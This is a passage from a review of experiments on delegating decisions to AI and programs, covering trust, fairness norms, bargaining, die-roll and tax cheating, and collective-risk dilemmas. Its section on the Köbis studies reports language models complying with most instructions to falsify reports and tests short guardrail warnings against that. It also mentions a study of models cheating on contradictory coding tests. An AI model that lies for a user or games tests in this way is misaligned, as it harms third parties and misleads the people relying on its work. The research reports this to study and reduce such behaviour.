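Lenders nevertheless preferred to delegate to the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that a repaid loan brings the lender 15 euros, and that borrowers repay 60 per cent of the loans she grants herself but 50 per cent of those an algorithm grants. Delegating would then cost her an average of 1.50 euros per loan, unless the algorithm chose borrowers who were more likely to repay. The decision rule treated q as a fixed property of the program, but here delegating lowers it, so a lender who judges an algorithm by its record on loans that people granted in person will expect too much of it.

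People may also withhold goodwill because they expect a machine to treat them badly. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment with five games in which participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. They cooperated and trusted less in all five because they expected the program to be self-serving and less fair than a person. Both players lost money as a result. The borrowers had a different motive, because they already had their loans and the algorithm could no longer treat them badly.

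### Whether a fair offer from a machine is as good

People might also hold a machine to a different standard of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate when a language model divides money on someone's behalf. Participants rated every whole-pound division of 10 pounds from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen division matched the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the view they thought most others held. The researchers define a social norm in this way.

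In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate different divisions of money were in a dictator game. They rated an equal split as most appropriate, whether a person or a language model chose it. But they rated the model's choice lower than the person's for every division that gave the recipient between 0 and 7 pounds. For the equal split, the difference was about 0.2 points, nearly a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale.

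Instructing an AI to be fair should reduce resentment, since people still rated a fair division much higher than a selfish one. But it may not eliminate resentment. If people think slightly less of an equal split because a machine made it, they object partly to the delegation itself.

The second experiment used an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. The 1,505 participants, from the United States, considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected this difference to be largest for low offers, but it was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. Perhaps turning down a person's generosity seems rude, and people feel less need to be polite to a machine.

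Participants' ratings of a decision to reject an offer did not differ significantly whether a model or a person made it. People may therefore accept a machine that rejects unfair offers on someone's behalf more readily than one that decides what to offer. However, the study measured opinions about hypothetical moves, and nobody lost money by rejecting an offer.

### Bargaining with a player labelled AI

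Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured the loss of goodwill in money. They analysed data from 2,234 participants, who bargained online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value every second, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

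Each player saw the other two players' labels, "Human" or "AI", but not her own. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled human.

Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled human. But about 71 per cent of the gap in earnings came from the worse terms that players labelled AI received when they were included. A player facing one opponent of each kind typically opened by offering 3.2 to 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to 2.6 to the one labelled AI.

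Godazgar and colleagues told participants that their group might include AI agents, or that some players might have delegated their decisions to one, but people made all the decisions. This breaks the rule against deception in experimental economics, but it is also the experiment's main strength. Real AI agents would probably have bargained differently from people, which would have made the effect of the label hard to isolate. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards. About 9 per cent said they had doubted that the players labelled AI were AI systems, so the gap might have been larger if everyone had believed the labels.

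A more serious uncertainty is that almost a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, many because they dropped out. The paper does not report whether people dropped out more often under one label than the other.

Godazgar and colleagues expected players to treat an AI better if it represented a person, since a low offer would then hurt someone. They found little sign of this. The gap was 16.0 pence when the instructions described AI players as independent agents and 14.8 pence when they described them as delegates. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the description made no difference, and the gap for delegates could be roughly half as large as for independent agents. Still, a person who sends an AI to bargain for her can't count on others to keep in mind that it represents her.

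Much of what the players labelled AI lost went to the others in their group. In groups where everyone was labelled AI, players earned 76.8 pence per round, only about 5 per cent less than the 80.5 pence earned in groups where everyone was labelled human. In mixed groups, the gap between players labelled AI and those labelled human was 22.3 pence when one AI faced two humans and 11.7 pence when two AIs faced one human. If real delegates meet the same treatment, the first person in a group to use one will lose the most, and the loss will shrink as others do the same.

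## Asking a machine to cheat: die rolls and taxes

Hüholt and Szech's donors had no money to gain by delegating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied principals whose delegates could earn them money by lying. The article reports 13 experiments in four studies. The researchers preregistered all the studies with human participants and did not deceive anyone.

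Most people pass up some chances to lie for money, because lying makes them look dishonest to themselves or to others. Call this moral cost m and the money gained by lying g. Someone who makes her own report lies when g > m. If she delegates, she gains only if the delegate goes along with the lie, which happens with probability k, and asking for a lie may cost her a different amount, n. She asks for it when

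kg > n.

Delegation can therefore increase dishonesty in two ways. People may feel less bad about asking a delegate to cheat than about lying themselves (n is smaller than m), or the delegate may be very likely to comply. Studies 1 and 2 test for the first effect, and Studies 3 and 4 test for both.

### Three ways to instruct a program

In the die-roll task, each participant reported the results of ten die rolls and received 1 US cent for each pip she reported. In many versions of the task only the participant sees the die, but here the rolls appeared on her screen, so the researchers could check every report, which tends to make people more honest. All participants saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying.

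Study 1 had 597 participants in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them either to report the die rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three delegation interfaces (ways of telling a machine what to do).

- With the rule table, the participant entered the number that the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, she chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one exaggerated some rolls, and one always reported a six.
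- With the goal dial, she chose one of seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Study 2, with 801 participants, was almost identical, except that people offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead. The Study 2 figures below cover only the people who delegated and a new control group.

| Who or what reported | Choice that counted as honest | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
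|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Ten true reports | About 95% | 90 to 98% | 93 to 99% |
| Program with a rule table | Six true rules | About 75% | 67 to 81% | 67 to 84% |
| Program with training data | The honest examples | About 50% | 43 to 60% | 37 to 58% |
| Program with a goal dial | The "maximize accuracy" setting | About 15% | 8 to 19% | 10 to 25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, since they could then profit without spelling out a lie. But in Study 2, about half of participants delegated whichever interface they were offered (53 per cent with the rule table, 51 per cent with training data and 50 per cent with the dial). People who chose to delegate were also about as dishonest as those who were required to. Both results suggest that participants did not seek out the program in order to cheat, but cheated once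 they had an easy way to do so.

The option to delegate may still have greatly increased cheating. If participants who kept the task were as honest as the control group, about 44 per cent of everyone offered the dial cheated, compared with about 5 per cent of people who had no program to use.

### Comparing a dial with a table of rules

The drop from 95 to 15 per cent is the study's most striking result, but "honest" means something slightly different in each row of the table. Entering a five next to a roll of three and moving the dial one notch away from "maximize accuracy" both count as partial cheating. But the participant who enters the five knows that she is asking for a false report, while the one who moves the dial may think that she is balancing two goals, both of which the researchers offered her.

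The interfaces also differ in how often they would count a careless participant as honest. Someone who clicked at random would count as honest one time in seven (14 per cent) on the dial and one time in three with the training data, but would almost never fill in the whole rule table truthfully. The share of honest participants on the dial was close to what random clicking would produce.

However, people did not click at random in a later experiment with the same dial, reported in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues. The 788 participants earned 1 penny per pip. When the dial had its original labels, 31 per cent chose maximum profit, 20 per cent chose the middle setting and 11 per cent chose maximum accuracy. The large share who chose maximum profit is better evidence of deliberate cheating than the small share who chose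 maximum accuracy, although some of those who chose the middle setting may have been compromising or unsure.

Köbis and colleagues also compared the final reported numbers, and their main findings held. This continuous measure answers the objection that strict categories turned many tiny exaggerations into a large effect. The dial's seven settings produced totals of 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the original labels earned 51 pence on average, including 16 of the 25 pence available from cheating.

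But the continuous measure is not strictly comparable across interfaces. Random settings on the dial would earn about 48 cents on average, whereas random entries in the rule table would earn about 35, the honest total. Careless participants therefore look dishonest on the dial but honest, on average, in the rule table. Carelessness probably does not explain most of a gap this large, but it could have widened the gap. A total also does not show what a participant using the dial thought she was asking for, because the researchers' formula, which she had not seen, turned her setting into reports.

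A supplementary experiment replaced the dial's labels with "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results were similar, so the original result did not depend on the words "accuracy" or "maximize". But neither pair of labels mentions a false report, so these experiments do not show whether people would choose the same settings if the labels made the lie plain.

### Not knowing and not saying

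A vague interface might make cheating easier because participants do not know exactly what the program will do, or because they never have to call it cheating. Engelmann and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiments, tested these explanations separately. They kept the dial but varied whether participants could preview the reports each setting would produce, and whether the ends of the dial were labeled "accuracy" and "profit" or "honesty" and "cheating".

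The labels had a clear effect, but the preview made no detectable difference. Participants with the preview chose an average setting of 4.28 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for those without it. Those with the preview looked at about 7.5 settings before deciding, while the other groups looked at 2.8, so they had not simply ignored the information.

| Labels on the dial | Chose full honesty | Chose maximum cheating | Average bonus |
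|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and profit | 11% | 31% | 51 pence |
| Honesty and cheating | 30% | 20% | 46 pence |

Uncertainty about the program's behaviour therefore seems to explain little of the cheating. Being able to call the cheating something harmless matters more. This fits what the economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the original research, suggested in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*: lying may hurt people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else towards it. She also called the study "well executed".

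The name explains only part of the result. Even when one end of the dial was labelled "maximize cheating", 70 per cent of participants chose something other than full honesty, compared with about 5 per cent who lied when they reported their own rolls in the original studies. Participants who selected "maximize cheating" could hardly deny to themselves that they had asked for it.

A participant who sets the dial to cheat may, however, think that cheating is allowed. Participants who report their own rolls are told to report what they see, so a false number breaks the instructions. A dial that researchers have built with a cheating setting looks more like a game in which every setting is a legal move. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that any setting other than full honesty breaks the rules. If most of them then chose honesty, the original dial would have measured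 what people thought was permitted more than their willingness to cheat through a machine.

The comparison between the rule table and self-reporting is easier to interpret, because in both conditions participants had to state a false number to cheat. The difference was substantial, at about 20 percentage points, and Köbis and colleagues had not predicted it. But the conditions differed in more than the presence of a program. Participants filled in the table for rolls that might come up, while self-reporters had already seen their roll, and lying about a hypothetical roll may feel less serious. A control group that filled in the same table to determine its own reports would show how much the program itself mattered.

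Studies 1 and 2 also lacked a human delegate. They show that people ask a program for lies they would not tell personally, and that they do so much more often with some interfaces than with others, but not that they would ask a person for fewer lies. A principal can also give a person a vague goal, as when a sales manager demands higher figures without asking how her staff achieve them.

### Asking a person and asking a language model

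Study 3 added the missing comparison between human and machine delegates by having principals instruct both in ordinary language. In random order, each of the 390 principals reported ten die rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot. One of the three tasks, chosen at random, determined their bonus. Principals then reviewed each instruction and stated what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. The researchers used these answers to classify the instructions as honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest.

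By this classification, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share of participants who cheated using the rule table and far below the shares who did so using training data or the dial. Instructions to the chatbot were not detectably more dishonest than instructions to the person. Human readers and GPT-4 judged the instructions without being told which kind of agent each was for, and they found no difference either. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

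The human readers judged that 40 per cent of instructions asked for some cheating, a higher overall rate than the principals admitted to. Principals may have understated their intentions, or readers may have seen hints that the writers didn't intend. Some instructions are hard to classify. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do the right thing but added that he or she "would not be too sad" to earn a little more.

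Study 4 repeated the comparison with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned 1 dollar kept 65 cents if she declared all of it and the whole dollar if she declared nothing. Unlike in the die-roll task, cheating kept money from a charity that most participants strongly supported.

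On average, principals intended the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference was statistically significant because each principal instructed both agents, which allowed a direct comparison of her two answers. But it was small, and the Red Cross would receive only about 0.7 cents less for every dollar earned. Köbis and colleagues point out that a gap of 2 percentage points could matter for a whole country's tax revenue, but that assumes the gap would carry over from a bonus task to tax returns.

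The difference did not clearly show up in the written instructions either. As in Study 3, human readers and GPT-4 found no significant difference between instructions for machines and instructions for people. Principals may have hoped for slightly more dishonesty from the machine, or remembered hoping for it, without saying so in a way an agent could act on.

When people give instructions in the same way, they ask machines and humans for roughly the same amount of cheating. The much higher rates in Studies 1 and 2 came from particular interfaces, which designers can change. People make more dishonest requests of a program with a profit dial than of one that needs explicit rules, even if the two programs produce the same reports.

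Principals can also cheat without giving any instruction, by choosing a delegate they expect to be dishonest. In another supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose agents after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is better evidence that people treat machine and human agents differently, although it concerns which agents they choose rather than what they ask agents to do.

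### Who carries out the instruction

The researchers passed the die-roll instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The people earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. Each person handled four instructions, and one of them, drawn at random, determined the bonus. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a person who was asked to report all sixes but reported honestly would earn 10 cents instead of 50 if that instruction was drawn. Refusing to cheat on that request therefore cost about 10 cents on average.

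According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions and GPT-4 with 93 per cent. The researchers did not tell the agents whether an instruction had been written for a person or a machine. The difference remained when each kind of agent received the instructions meant for the other, so it cannot be due to principals explaining themselves better to machines.

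In the tax task, people complied fully with 26 per cent of instructions to cheat, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. The full results are more complicated than these two figures.

| What the principal intended | Agent | Declared all income | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full honesty | Person | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| | GPT-4 | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Partial cheating | Person | 57% | 41% | 2% |
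| | GPT-4 | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | Person | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| | GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When principals wanted to declare no income, GPT-4 and human agents declared all the income equally often. Otherwise, GPT-4 nearly always declared nothing, while people more often declared part of the income, which deprived the charity of less money. The tax results therefore do not show that people refused to cheat and GPT-4 did not. Some of the full declarations may also have been responses to instructions too vague for either a person or a program to recognise as a request to cheat.

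Vague instructions often failed. When principals wanted to declare only part of their income, both kinds of agent usually declared all of it. A principal who only hints at cheating, to keep her conscience clear, risks the agent missing the hint. The goal dial in Study 1 didn't carry this risk, because the program converted every setting above the lowest into a higher total.

About 14 per cent of the die-roll instructions asked for full cheating. At the compliance rates above, 100 delegated tasks would produce about 6 complete sets of false reports if people carried them out and 13 if GPT-4 did. In the tax task, where about 10 per cent of instructions asked for full cheating, the numbers would be about 3 and 6. GPT-4's higher compliance would roughly double full cheating in both tasks, with no change in what principals wanted.

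Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to guilt. A human agent who lies for someone else feels some guilt and earns too little to make up for it, whereas a program feels none. This explains the people's behaviour better than the model's, because companies train language models to refuse some requests, and a model may therefore refuse a dishonest instruction without feeling guilt. GPT-4 refused more often with taxes than with dice, and the researchers suggest this may be because tax evasion is a well-known wrong. Whether a model complies depends on what its developers trained it to recognise and refuse, which can change between versions.

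### Other models and added warnings

The researchers tested three more models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without any added warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions and the other models, including GPT-4, with 98 per cent. Compliance was lower in the tax task, but all four models still complied more than half the time. Across both tasks, the press release reports compliance rates of 58 to 98 per cent for the models and 25 to 40 per cent for people.

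They then tested guardrails, which were short warnings added to the text a model receives. The warnings ranged from a general reminder about honesty to an explicit ban on false reports in the task at hand. The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, where a company puts standing instructions that users do not see, or at the end of the principal's message.

Warnings generally reduced compliance, and the explicit ban at the end of the principal's message worked best. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the models, became mostly honest whichever warning it received. The three newer models still complied most of the time unless the principal's message included the explicit ban. In the tax task, milder warnings in the same position were enough for every model except Llama 3.3.

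This is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent misuse, because a person who intends to cheat will not add a ban on cheating to her own request. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to anticipate the task, and general reminders were less effective. But the experiment tested only a few sentences of added text. Developers can also change a model's training, which these experiments did not attempt.

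Companies may have little commercial reason to make models refuse. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Köbis argues that a model that bends the rules may attract more users than a stricter competitor. The principals who preferred dishonest agents in the supplementary study behaved as he fears customers would. But they had only a few cents at stake, and a customer who relies on a model for her accounts has reason to worry if it lies easily.

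### How often people would delegate

Köbis and colleagues expect machine delegation to increase the total amount of cheating, even if people ask for no more cheating when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to a person. Machines make delegation easy, so people will delegate more often, and some of what they delegate will be dishonest. This argument depends on how willing people are to hand over tasks of this kind.

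After reporting for themselves and instructing both kinds of agent, 74 per cent of principals in Study 3 said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future, as did the same share in Study 4. Honest participants said this most often, but most of those who had cheated said it too. In the interview, Rahwan says the team had expected people to delegate willingly so that they could profit with less moral discomfort.

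The 74 per cent is a stated preference about an unpaid future choice, whereas in Study 2 about half of participants actually delegated. Effort may explain some of the difference. Choosing a dial setting takes a moment, while writing instructions for reporting ten numbers can take longer than reporting them. People might feel differently about a task that takes a weekend, such as a real tax return. The preference also fits the wish for control seen in the investment experiments, since most participants wanted neither a machine nor a person to take over.

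Köbis and colleagues recommend always giving people the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. Participants in Study 2 had this option, but about half delegated anyway. The option also does not prevent dishonest requests from those who still delegate.

### Small stakes and old models

Earlier research found that people who lie in the die-roll task are also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or deceive customers, and that behaviour in tax games predicts real tax compliance. But these findings concern people who report for themselves. Nobody has shown that the setting a person chooses on a profit dial predicts what they would ask an accountant, or an accounting program, to do.

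The small stakes make it even harder to extrapolate from these results. Participants could gain at most 25 cents in the die-roll task, so honesty cost them little and lying did little harm. Larger sums would raise g, the gain from lying, but they could also raise the moral cost and make people afraid of being caught. No one in these experiments risked a fine or the kind of punishment that participants could impose in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment. In the tax task, the researchers dropped 257 of the 993 people they had recruited because their instructions made no sense. Most of them had misunderstood how to report income. Actual users who misunderstand a task still get a result from the machine, so the tax experiment leaves out a difficulty of real delegation.

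Studies 1 and 2 used simple programs that did what the interface specified, so newer language models give no reason to doubt what they found about principals. The compliance rates, however, describe four models that the researchers tested in late 2024 and early 2025 or before, and developers have since superseded all of them. Current models may refuse more or fewer of these instructions, and the old percentages don't indicate which. There appears to be no published re-run of the experiments on 2026 models, no independent replication and no published critique.

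Newer work on dishonest models mostly addresses a different question. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives seven language models a coding task in which one test contradicts the written instructions, so an honest agent cannot pass every test. Each model works alongside another agent that either cheats and justifies it or responds legitimately. The experiment measures whether a model cheats when no principal has asked it to. A model could do that yet refuse a person who told it to report ten sixes, or the reverse.

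## Cooperating through a programmed delegate

In the die-roll and tax experiments, principals could profit from a delegate that lied for them. A delegate can also keep a principal to a plan that benefits her whole group, even when she is tempted to abandon it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups cooperate more when their members act through simple programs.

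The experiments used the collective-risk dilemma, a game that models problems such as climate change, where a group has to pay now to avoid a loss later. Six players each start with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left. If it holds less, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything.

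If all six players contribute 2 units in every round, the account reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If one of them contributes nothing in the last round, the account stops at 118. She has 22 units left and the others have 20, but all six now have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping what they have left. Her expected payoff is 2.2 units and everyone else's is 2, so the group's expected earnings fall from 120 units to 12.2.

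A group can also reach the target very unequally. If four players contribute 2 units per round, one contributes 4 and one contributes nothing, the account again reaches 120. The four keep 20 units each, the generous player keeps nothing and the free-rider keeps 40. Players who notice a free-rider may stop contributing out of anger or fear of being exploited, causing the group to miss a target it could still have reached.

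### Choosing or configuring an agent

In one version of the experiment, 90 participants at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mostly students, each chose one of five agents to play all ten rounds.

- Three agents contributed a fixed amount in every round: 0, 2 or 4 units.
- A reciprocal agent contributed only if the other five players had put in at least 10 units between them in the previous round.
- A compensating agent contributed only if the others had put in 10 units or less.

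Five players contribute 10 units in total if each gives a fair share of 2. All the agents stopped contributing once the account reached the target. The researchers labelled the agents only with letters, so participants could not tell from the names which choice was fair. Participants could watch their agent play but not intervene.

In a second version, 48 participants configured an agent themselves. They set its first contribution and a threshold for the others' total contribution in the previous round. They then decided how much it should contribute when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold. Participants could create more than 800 different agents, so they could not have been forced to cooperate by having too few agents to choose from.

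| Players | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents chosen from the five | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents configured by participants | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Groups of agents succeeded more often than groups of people, but the comparison involves very few groups. Across both kinds of agents, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 human groups. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to play directly or through an agent. Human success rates can vary between experiments. When Milinski and colleagues ran the game with the same 90 per cent risk, 5 of their 10 human groups reached the target.

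The participants' choices give a better idea of what they wanted. Among those who picked a ready-made agent, the most common choices were the one that always contributed 2 and the one that compensated. Fewer picked the agent that never contributed than the researchers' model of human play had predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that most participants said they had wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own earnings.

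Of the agents that participants configured, 31 per cent always contributed 2 units and 41 per cent compensated when others fell short. About 10 per cent reciprocated, and 8 per cent never contributed. Few people wrote a rule that would punish a group for falling behind. Many people who play for themselves also compensate, but they tend to wait to see what the others do and make up the shortfall only in the last rounds.

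Individual payoffs varied more in the groups with agents than in the human-only groups. This is a drawback of delegating, because a participant whose agent gives 4 units every round cannot cut back when she sees someone else giving nothing.

Afterwards, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time than use an agent. Those who had configured their own agent were more willing to use one again. These preferences resemble the wish for control in the investment experiments, but participants who configured an agent gave up less control than an investor who hands over her portfolio. They had decided in advance what the agent would do in every situation, so they gave up only the chance to change their minds later.

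### Bargaining and driving through an agent

Earlier bargaining experiments had suggested that people act more fairly when they use an agent. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) asked 197 online workers to divide 20 lottery tickets with someone else. Each worker made one offer in an ultimatum game and one in an impunity game, in which a recipient who rejects the offer loses only their own share. Some workers made their offers directly, and others programmed an agent to make them. The researchers told participants that the recipient was either a person or an agent acting for a person, but disclosed afterwards that it was always a script.

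Workers who used an agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for those who made the offer themselves. But workers offered less to an agent representing someone (6.34 tickets) than to a person (7.27). Similarly, players labelled AI got worse terms in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment. If the two effects add, they roughly cancel, and two people who both use agents would treat each other about as fairly as two people who deal directly.

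In a second experiment, 198 workers received an offer of only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Those who responded directly accepted 62 per cent of the time, and those who had programmed an agent accepted 39 per cent. De Melo and colleagues interpret the lower acceptance rate as greater concern for fairness, following the usual definition in economics, by which a fair person rejects unequal offers as well as making equal ones. A responder who rejects 3 tickets in the ultimatum game loses those 3, and the proposer loses the other 17.

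In one negotiation experiment, people faced a counterpart who kept making tough, unfair offers. Those who acted through an agent were less likely to concede, and also less likely to reach an agreement. Programming an agent may therefore help a group reach a shared target but make it harder for two people to strike an unequal bargain that would still leave both better off.

In a *social dilemma*, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all of them do. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo and colleagues studied a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles. Participants cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove themselves. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers took part in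 the experiments, many more than in the Brussels study.

De Melo and colleagues' explanation is that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less salient. They also report evidence that the effect extends beyond vehicles. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to expect more selfishness.

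Experience can change what people ask of an agent. In the driving study, it influenced how participants programmed their vehicles. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent may change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically. The instructions someone gives an agent in the first half-hour may therefore be a poor predictor of what she would ask of it after a year.

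### A written plan without a machine

Programming an agent changes several things at once. The principal decides in advance, often has to consider situations that may never arise, and cannot react once the game begins. A machine also carries out her decision. The main rival explanation for the results is that the machine itself has no effect, and that people would be just as fair or cooperative if they wrote down a plan and had to stick to it.

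Economists already had a way to test this, the strategy method. A participant states in advance what she would do in every possible situation, and the researchers apply whichever answer fits. De Melo and colleagues cite Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis of ultimatum games, in which the strategy method raised both offers and rejections of unfair offers. Their own experiments with agents had produced the same pattern. The experiment on rejections was especially open to this explanation, because workers with an agent gave an answer for every possible offer, while the others responded only to the offer they received.

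De Melo and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which some participants stated their decisions in advance without programming an agent. Like people who programmed agents, these participants showed more concern for fairness than people who decided directly. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) also report that earlier work found no significant difference between stating decisions in advance (the strategy method) and delegating to an agent. These findings are good reason to doubt that the machine is what makes people fairer, though they don't prove that the two methods are equivalent.

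However, being unable to react cannot explain everything. In a one-shot ultimatum game, proposers move first and have nothing to react to, yet those who programmed an agent offered more than those who made the offer themselves. Deciding ahead of time may have led the proposers with agents to think about what a fair rule would be. The difference was less than one ticket (p = 0.043), so it may be partly due to chance.

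Results from bargaining also may not carry over to cooperation. De Melo and colleagues note that Brandts and Charness found no difference between the strategy method and direct play in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, or in the similar game of chicken. These games resemble the collective-risk dilemma more than the ultimatum game does. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had no group that wrote plans without an agent, so their experiment cannot show whether the programs mattered.

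Their preferred explanation is commitment. A player who sees others contribute nothing in the third round may want to retaliate, but she can't if she has already chosen an agent that contributes 2 units in every round. Choosing in advance also makes her think about the final outcome before anyone's free-riding has annoyed her. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any binding plan, with or without a machine.

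The strategy method also makes the plan binding, because the researchers apply a participant's answers even if she would later have changed her mind, so it cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of commitment. A better test would ask some participants to write a plan and then let them depart from it. If they cooperated as much as people with agents, planning alone would be enough to produce that cooperation. If they dropped their plans as soon as they saw signs of a free-rider, commitment would matter, and a program would be a convenient way to provide it.

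Planning ahead does not make people behave better in every setting, as the dishonest rule tables in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments showed.

### When participants can revise their agents

Agents in the Brussels experiment played only once, so participants had no chance to rethink their commitment. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) gave participants that chance in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. They recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four. Each player had 40 units, and the group had ten rounds to collect 80. After the game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game with the same group, and participants with agents could reprogram them before it began.

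The researchers also reduced the risk of losing everything from 90 to 50 per cent. If nobody contributes, each player now has an even chance of keeping 40 units, or 20 on average, which is the same amount each keeps if all contribute equally and reach the target. Narrowly missing the target is much worse than either outcome. If the account stops at 78, players have 20.5 units left on average, and the even chance of losing everything reduces their expected payoff to 10.25.

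Participants who used an agent chose its first contribution and how it would respond to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They could also choose a total in the shared account at which the agent would switch to a second set of rules. Some groups could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and others could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

The results contradict the earlier finding that agents help groups succeed. When players could choose from five possible contributions, 91 per cent of the groups that played directly reached the target in each game, but only about half of the groups that used agents did. With three possible contributions, the success rates did not differ significantly. Across both settings, 42 of 71 groups with agents (59 per cent) succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups without them (84 per cent).

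Unwillingness to contribute does not explain these failures. Participants with agents contributed something in more rounds than those who played directly. When the choice was between 0, 2 and 4 units, their groups also put significantly more into the account, averaging 91.8 units in the first game and 79.9 in the second. But an average close to 80 does not prevent failures if some groups collect 100 and others 60. People who played directly could see how much was missing and adjust, so their groups' totals stayed close to the target.

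As in Brussels, groups with agents had more unequal outcomes, with more players who consistently gave more than their fair share. Most participants had programmed their agents to respond to others, but during play the agents' contributions usually settled at a nearly fixed level. Some agents made up for others' low contributions throughout the game, and the participants who had programmed them could not intervene until it ended.

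The case for agents looks stronger in the second game. Participants with agents raised their contributions if their group had failed in the first game and lowered them if it had succeeded, which is consistent with correcting mistakes. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, and failed more often. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who configure an agent decide in a "cold" state and are less inclined to punish others than people who react during the game.

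This conclusion is tentative because only seven of the groups that played directly had failed in the first game. Participants with agents also had more information, because they could see between games how the others had programmed theirs. Someone who learns that a low contributor's agent would have given more in a different group may be more willing to forgive that person. This information, rather than a calmer state of mind, could explain why these groups kept trying.

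The two experiments differ in group size, risk, how participants configured their agents and where they took part, so comparing them cannot show why agents appeared to help in one but not the other. The larger risk in Brussels gave participants a much stronger reason to reach the target. Coordinating without agents may also have been harder with six players.

Terrucha and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to study when delegation helps people who make mistakes. In the model, players who act for themselves may contribute the wrong amount in any round. Players who delegate can make a mistake only before the game, by configuring an agent wrongly or picking the wrong one, and the agent then follows the flawed strategy without error. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups with configured agents succeeded more often than groups without agents if the probability of an error was below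 about 16 per cent. For ready-made agents, the limit was about 45 per cent.

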